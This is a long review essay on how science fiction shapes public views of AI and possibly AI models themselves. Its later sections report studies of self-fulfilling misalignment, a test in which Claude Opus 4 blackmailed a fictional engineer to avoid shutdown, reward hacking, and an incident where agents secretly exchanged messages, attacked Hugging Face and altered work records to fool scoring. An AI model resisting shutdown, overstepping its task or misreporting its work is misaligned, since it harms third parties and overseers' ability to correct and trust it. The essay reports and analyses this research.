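In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people whether science fiction had influenced their view of AI, and 113 said it had, at least slightly. The researchers had looked for participants in online forums about science fiction and AI, then among their own contacts, and 41 of the 121 had doctorates. Even with a better sample, asking people directly would show only what they believe influenced them.

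### Imagining a future and expecting it

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) separates imagination, what people are able to picture, from expectation, what they think is likely. A person can describe a robot war in detail without thinking that one will happen. Most surveys measure only expectation, so they could miss any influence science fiction has on imagination.

Vicsek and Pinter's study draws on interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in computing. Half took part between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the rest between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately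 what the student expected to happen. Vicsek and Pinter then grouped the answers by theme and compared what students said about themselves with what they did in the interview.

Students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. At some point, about a third just named a well-known film or series and assumed the interviewer would understand. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!"

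Students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. They hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, leaving life much as it is now but with fewer chores. Very few could think of a helpful example from fiction. More than half said the bad future was easier to imagine. A smaller group said the good future was easier, though Vicsek and Pinter suspect some of them were expressing a hope.

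The students expected much milder outcomes. They generally thought that films exaggerate real problems, and they considered the worst scenarios unlikely and 100 or 200 years away. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. A few disliked the films' gloom so much that they had become more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

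Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them at all, but seven of these eight brought it up without prompting. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If this is common, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate the influence of fiction, because non-viewers will have picked up the same ideas from jokes, pictures and conversations.

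People can mention a film without having got an idea from it. Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger held 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews in Britain about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. According to Pintér, people often mentioned science fiction ironically or as a joke, and used it more to illustrate a view than as a source of facts. A Hungarian student who says "Terminator" may also be using a convenient name for a worry that came from somewhere else.

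Vicsek and Pinter think that people get not only names from films but whole plots, with characters and turning points, and that students struggled to imagine good futures because they had no comparable plots to borrow. They call this difference an "AI futures imagination gap" and argue that it has political consequences. People who cannot picture a desirable future in any detail have trouble demanding one, so public debate concentrates on preventing harm. The most vivid dangers also seem remote, and they may draw attention away from biased algorithms, lost jobs and misinformation. People may also dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

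As a remedy, Vicsek and Pinter suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. They want the results to reach schools, the media and policymakers. They also warn that technology companies or people in rich countries could present their own interests as a vision for everyone.

The interviews are good evidence that these students found bad futures easier to describe, but much weaker evidence of why. One student said that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama. If so, good futures may be hard to describe because little goes wrong in them, and the same difficulty may explain the shortage of utopian films. An experiment could test this by giving some people a detailed story about a good future and then asking everyone to invent a different good future.

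The political part of the argument has even less evidence behind it. Nobody measured whether students with richer hopes were more politically active, and people can organise effectively against something without agreeing on a utopia, as campaigners against autonomous weapons have. Vicsek and Pinter also treat a machine takeover as a distant distraction from present problems, a view with which Amodei, for one, would disagree.

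### Reminders and frightening names

In 2013 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment in a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They describe it in an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. Half the sample first said which popular films and series they had seen from a list, then answered questions about the weapons. The other half answered the weapons questions first. Young and Carpenter also tested whether using the phrase "killer robots" in a question changed people's answers.

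Neither the phrase nor the reminder of films made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that support for a ban stayed the same whether a question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a neutral description. The campaigners' choice of words does not seem to have turned people against the weapons, although supporters of the weapons have accused campaigners of frightening the public with images from films.

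People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the keenest fans were even more opposed if they had answered the questions about films first. Only the order of the questions was random, so the experiment suggests that thinking about films pushed these fans a little further, but not that watching films made them opponents in the first place. According to Pintér, viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were also more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*, but this doesn't show that the series caused the difference either.

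Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population. But their experiment tested the effect of reminding people of films they had already seen. If thirty years of Terminator films had made nearly everyone slightly more hostile to armed robots, one more reminder would change very little, and the experiment would find no effect. The respondents' own explanations are better evidence for their conclusion, because people who said why they objected to the weapons mostly gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

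Experiments that vary how a text presents AI have had mixed results. Obozintsev found that a text that presented AI positively and compared it to Pandora's box produced stronger positive emotions, but found no other clear effects on what people felt or thought. James Bingaman and colleagues combined similar texts with pictures, some from films, and Pintér reports that these combinations affected support for developing or banning AI. Neither experiment tested a story, so they are more useful for judging news coverage than fiction.

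### A short story and a feature film

Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, introduced 75 participants to Telenoid, a remote-controlled robot with a humanlike face and stumps for arms. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story, some read a leaflet of facts about the robot, and the rest read nothing. Those who had read the story found Telenoid significantly less eerie than either of the other groups did. They also found it more appealing, according to OnFiction (2015), a website about the psychology of fiction.

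The leaflet group is the most useful part of the design because it helps separate the effect of the story from the effect of knowing what the robot was. The leaflet worked less well than the story, so something about the story itself probably helped. Mara and Appel's analysis suggests that readers found the robot less disturbing because they saw it as more human. But they measured reactions to a single meeting, with about 25 people in each group if the groups were equal, and one story cannot represent science fiction. A story in which Telenoid attacked its operator might have had the opposite effect.

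Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, used a whole film and checked whether its effects lasted. They randomly assigned students to watch one of two little-known films from 2012, *Robot and Frank* or *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the first, a gentle version of the reinterpretation plot, a robot carer helps an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory plan burglaries because the activity is good for his mind. The second is about a man who says he has built a time machine, and has no robots. The researchers excluded students who already knew one of the films or missed the second questionnaire, which left 29 in the robot group and 27 in the other.

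Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a service robot could do for elderly people. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and it was still 0.97 points when they answered again about two weeks later.

The film did not make students noticeably more willing to use such a robot or get one for a relative. The average difference was 0.16 of a point, but the experiment had too few students to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.65.

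Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect on willingness of 0.30. They reason in three steps.

1. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot.
2. Students with a clearer idea felt that the robot fitted better with their own lives and principles.
3. Students who felt this were more willing to use one.

Only the first step rests on random assignment. The other two are correlations between answers in the same questionnaire, so they have the same weakness as the surveys. The figures also imply that the film reduced willingness by other routes. The indirect effect of 0.30 and the direct effect of 0.03 add up to 0.33, but the total effect is 0.16, which leaves about −0.17 for the other routes. Appel and colleagues suggest that some people may like a technology less once they understand it.

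A newer study with 128 engineering students is harder to interpret. Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini showed the students science fiction films and gave them an article about people interacting with robots. Afterwards, nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. Pintér objects that the study does not establish what the students thought beforehand. If nearly half already believed in a takeover, the films may not have changed anyone's view.

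### Why some studies find fear and others familiarity

The researchers measured different attitudes, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Sundar and colleagues, Mara and Appel, and Appel and colleagues mostly asked about robots that a person might meet or own. Liang and Lee asked about fear of autonomous machines, and Young and Carpenter asked about weapons. Someone could feel comfortable with a robot carer after watching *Robot and Frank* and still fear a computer that controls missiles.

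The choice of story probably also matters. Both experiments that introduced a robot through a story or film used one meant for contact with people, and Appel and colleagues say that a story about dangerous technology might have given more negative results. Science fiction includes many friendly machines, so a question about how much of it someone watches groups fans of *WALL-E* with fans of *The Terminator*.

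None of these experiments measured whether a story makes people expect machines to have goals of their own. Finding a robot less eerie or opposing autonomous weapons is not a belief about a machine's aims. In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to watch one of three films: *Colossus*, a film about an obedient but dangerous machine, or a film with no machines. Months later, they would ask the participants how a real AI system might behave. Even this would measure only the effect of one more film, since almost all of them would already know about Skynet.

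### Experience with real AI

Until recently, most people had little except fiction to base their ideas about AI on. Many of the students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in 2021 and 2022 had used only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and relied more on that experience and less on films. They also talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Students in the first round had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for a long time, if ever, but this belief had largely disappeared by the second.

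The two rounds involved different students, so Vicsek and Pinter could not track how any one student's views changed. News coverage of AI had also grown between the rounds. Experience made films seem less believable to some students, who felt the exaggeration was even greater than they had thought, but others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently.

Research in other countries also suggests that real systems have become people's usual example of AI. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?* reports on three American focus groups about fake video, in which people mentioned ChatGPT more prominently than any other kind of AI. Films may still be a person's earliest memory of AI. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes a British health consultation in which one participant had probably first learned of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's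 films and thought of it as a fantasy world.

Meeting a real machine can reduce fears that came from fiction. Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues studied reactions to a robot designed for city streets and reported in 2013, according to Pintér's summary, that people who met it adjusted their hopes and fears to what it could do. But this was a single robot with limited abilities, and a chatbot more capable than people expected could increase those fears.

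People in Britain have become more familiar with AI but not more hopeful about it. In the third round of the government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a third of people said they used chatbots at least once a month, and more people than before said they understood AI. But a growing share expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and "scary" was still one of the words people commonly used about it. The survey does not show that using chatbots made people pessimistic, because other things, including the news, changed during the same years.

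Some of the strongest current worries about AI have little to do with rebellious machines. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a survey in which people were particularly concerned about jobs, especially for young people starting work. An AI system could take someone's job while following their employer's instructions exactly. Two thirds of respondents wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and one in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest.

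## AI models trained on stories about rebellious machines

Science fiction may also influence AI systems themselves. Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text, including novels about rebellious machines, summaries of the *Terminator* films and long arguments about whether AI will turn on people. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on this text may imitate the rebellious machines, so stories meant as warnings could help cause the behavior they warned about.

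### From predicting text to playing a character

A developer first trains a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an online introduction, gives the example of an unfinished moisturizer review, which the model has to continue with the most likely text. To do this for every kind of text, a model has to learn how a satisfied customer, an angry lawyer or a murderous computer would write.

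The developer then trains the model to behave as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this training selects and refines one of the many characters the model has already learned to imitate. On this view, someone using a chatbot is interacting with something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Two earlier online essays, Janus's "Simulators" and nostalgebraist's "The Void", described models similarly.

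The assistant is an AI, and until recently most talking AIs people had written about were fictional. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* names HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples of the "concerning baggage" that comes with being an AI. It recommends that developers invent better role models and add them to the training text.

Models can apply a description of an AI to themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a test in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When prompted as Latent's AI, the model answered in German. In the same way, a model might learn from many stories that AIs resist being switched off, and then resist when someone threatens to switch it off.

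Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI as behaving badly. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set it out in an essay he posted as TurnTrout (2025), *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. His central example is a blog post, rather than a story, about how powerful models will probably have bad goals. He suggests that training a powerful model to predict such a post makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models first, then compare remedies on a small scale before asking a large company to try them.

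Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He pointed out that much of the bad behavior researchers have found in models closely matches what people had already described online. The writers may have predicted well, researchers may find only what they look for, or the writing may have helped cause the behavior.

Training text about a deceptive AI probably influenced a model's behavior in at least one case. Anthropic reported that during training its Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, most likely because it had trained on published transcripts of that work. Those transcripts were research records, so this case is not evidence that novels have the same effect.

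### The *Alignment Pretraining* experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by training four main versions of a model from scratch, each on different text. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and each learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

- The first used ordinary web text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
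- For the second, a program removed documents that mentioned AI or described intelligent machines behaving badly. It flagged about 9 per cent of the text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating some of the rest.
- The third used ordinary text plus artificial documents about AIs that choose harmful actions. These made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The fourth used ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents about AIs that face similar choices and behave well.

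The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good action and a bad one. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The bad action always had a practical benefit that would help with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers asked each question in eight ways, with four wordings and both orders of the answers, because small models tend to favour whichever answer comes first.

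Another AI model wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the researchers produced matching training documents, averaging about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad ones per question. The other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, have no matching documents, so they test whether a lesson carries over to new situations.

All four models then went through the same further training, which included about two million example conversations. The table shows the share of bad choices before and after this training, when the prompt told the model it was an AI.

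| Training text | Articles, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, before | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |

Removing text about AI from the training data made the models behave better, which supports the hypothesis. Their results moved away from the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that they had not merely become confused about AI.

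Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference remained after later training, and also when the prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. With that prompt, on the article questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the model with good examples 9 per cent. Removing the AI text as well as adding good examples brought the rate down to 4 per cent before later training, but after that training the combination was hardly better than adding good examples alone.

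Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of their good documents show an AI considering the harmful action and explaining why it rejects it. A model that has never seen text about AI has no such reasoning to draw on when it faces the same choice. However, the comparison is slightly biased against removing text about AI, because the researchers wrote the good documents with the test's situations in mind. The textbook questions reduce this bias but do not eliminate it, since they cover many of the same dangers.

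The results for bad examples fit the hypothesis less well. Before later training, these examples raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. After later training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has learned what it looks like.

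Bad examples did lasting harm when they came late in training. The researchers trained another model on ordinary text, then briefly on text that was half bad examples. It chose badly on the article questions about 74 per cent of the time, and about 47 per cent of the time after later training, compared with 41 per cent for a model trained only on ordinary text. But novels and film summaries are normally spread throughout a model's training, more like the bad examples that did no lasting harm.

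The experiment has other limits. The models chose between two written answers, which is much easier than carrying out a deception, and they were too weak to attempt one. Training each model cost about $35,000, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much the results varied by chance. The models' later training also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, although large companies now rely on it heavily.

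Other work suggests that what a model learns from documents can fade with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents to make it more compassionate toward animals. It scored 77 per cent on their test, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Tice and colleagues used millions of documents, which may be why their effect lasted through much more training.

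### How much of the text was fiction

The experiment tested the effect of writing about AI in general. The artificial documents included science fiction passages and film summaries, but also research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. The main results do not separate these types, so the share of the effect that came from fiction is unknown.

The removal program was just as broad. Its list had 685 terms, including 32 names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet. Technical terms such as "neural networks" were among the most common reasons for removing a document. One removed document was a news report about a university discussion of military ethics. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent could have come from removing stories, safety research, news or all three.

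A smaller test did use fiction alone, though only about good AIs. The researchers rewrote classic novels to include a kind AI, such as a cheerful, loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. They also produced nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with a made-up name. Neither set improved behavior nearly as much as the documents about specific dangerous choices.

The researchers offer several possible explanations. Most of a novel's words describe scenery, plot and other characters. Its AI may never face a decision like those in the test, and small models may be unable to apply the lesson of a raft trip to a question about shutdown. If stories about good machines teach a model so little, stories about evil machines might not teach it much either, but nobody tested this. HAL does face a decision about shutdown, so *2001* could teach a model more than the new *Huckleberry Finn*.

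Some people had already begun planning for more good stories. According to Transformer, one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". Another proposal is to leave the frightening stories in the training text but label them as bad, so that a model learns to recognise and avoid the behavior they depict.

### What Anthropic says about blackmail

Anthropic has made the strongest claim that fiction affected a real product. In one of its tests, which used an invented company and invented people, a model reads the company's email and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the man responsible is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* says that Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

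In May 2026 the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Euronews (2026) reported this more narrowly, as a finding about "fictional stories". But the longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), does say that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations that didn't involve an AI able to send emails or use other tools by itself. The situation was unfamiliar, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI would act.

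They tested this by changing the AI's name in a similar scenario, which involved sabotaging cancer research. Claude behaved noticeably worse under randomly chosen names than under its own, though it often behaved badly as Claude too. This is good evidence that behavior depends on which character the model is playing. It doesn't show much about where the character came from, because news reports and safety research also describe AIs that are not called Claude.

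The researchers then trained a model on invented stories about AIs with good values, none specifically about blackmail or the other tests. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reports that sabotage of the cancer research fell from over 65 per cent to about 45 per cent. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

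Later stories described a character's thoughts as well as its actions, and showed it handling criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these reduced bad behavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure why the stories worked, and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. These results are more encouraging for fiction than those from the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, perhaps because the models were more capable or because the stories explained the characters' reasons.

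But a model that improves after training on stories about kind AIs could still have learned blackmail from accounts of human blackmailers. The most efficient remedy was training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises a person with an ethical problem, rather than on fiction. It cut the average rate of bad behavior on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. To show that science fiction caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without science fiction and see whether it still blackmailed people.

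The model's written reasoning also suggests a simpler explanation, that it worked out from its instructions why it should avoid being shut down. In one version of the test, those instructions were to serve American interests. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce a passage in which a model wrote that being shut down would end its ability to do this, so it had to prevent the shutdown. Susan Calvin attributes the same reasoning to the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", and a model might have picked it up from Asimov or from the many essays about instrumental goals. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that AIs in stories and real AIs both resist being switched off because doing so makes sense given their goals.

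### Asking Claude not to copy the stories

In January 2026, after the blackmail tests but before this explanation of them, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the character and values it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity, which can differ from the AIs in stories. Anthropic recommends better role models for AI and describes the constitution as a step toward them.

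Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that Claude may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, without knowing it, because of errors in how the company specified its values or trained it. Such errors could give bad values even to a model that knew nothing about fictional machines like HAL. Because of this risk, the constitution asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it is confident in its own judgment.

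### Training for high scores

The main rival explanation is that models misbehave because training rewards high scores. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. If the model can get a good score by cheating, training strengthens cheating. This can happen even if the model was never trained on stories about rebellious machines. Wiener warned about badly specified aims like these in 1960.

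Anthropic considered this explanation for the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues reject it mainly because the models they studied behaved better as reinforcement learning went on. However, this training was chosen to discourage harmful behavior, so it is a weak test of whether training on other tasks, such as writing code to pass a check, encourages cheating. They acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

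An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 fits the rival explanation better. The company was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and wrote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. Many of the agents had a task that the test's designers had accidentally made impossible to complete in the intended way. These agents started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check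 how they had got them.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face grew out of their efforts to get around this imagined check. METR concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They tried to alter records of their work, but mostly to fool the scoring program.

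The agents in this account behaved roughly as one would expect after training that rewarded high scores and did not sufficiently discourage cheating. Nothing they did resembled Skynet's war on humanity. They were not resisting shutdown or seeking revenge, and some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

However, the investigation did not establish how training produced the motive. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and had to use AI models to read most of the material. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say this left out nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to find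 out how motives like these arise from training and from the conditions in which agents work.

One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, pointed out several parallels with "The Terrarium", a story published on the same site in which agents also use emotional language to persuade others to sacrifice themselves. The resemblance is striking, but there is no evidence that the story influenced the agents in the report. The story's author may have known how real agents behave when they are running out of time to finish a task.

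The two explanations can also work together. Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in training could become malicious in unrelated ways and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked it to cheat, it no longer became malicious. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. The model learned to cheat from the reward, but it apparently also learned that its character was the kind of AI that cheats, and its idea of what else such an AI does may have come from stories.

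### Which plot fits

Of the five plots, the one about conflicting orders best fits the start of the Hugging Face incident. The agents had to complete a task in a particular way, which did not work for many of them. Like HAL, the agents found a way out that nobody had intended, whereas Speedy ran in circles.

The agents' behavior fits the idea of literal obedience only if the score counts as their order. They were instructed to use a particular flaw in the software, which even read literally did not cover an attack on another company. But if training had taught the agents to get the highest score they could, the attack served that aim quite well. Learning how the scoring worked was then an instrumental goal, like getting the launch codes in *WarGames*.

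METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task, so it was not a clear case of reinterpretation like that of Asimov's Machines, which believe that the First Law requires what they do. The agents did not need to believe that anyone had authorised the attack to join it. At least one agent that came across it decided that it was malicious and stayed out.

The blackmail is closer to reinterpreting an order. The model justified threatening a man over his affair by citing its order to serve American interests, though it admitted that this was an "ethical gray area". Neither this model nor the agents seem to have resented the people they worked for, so neither case fits well with the plot of revolt that people usually have in mind when they worry about a model learning from *The Terminator*.
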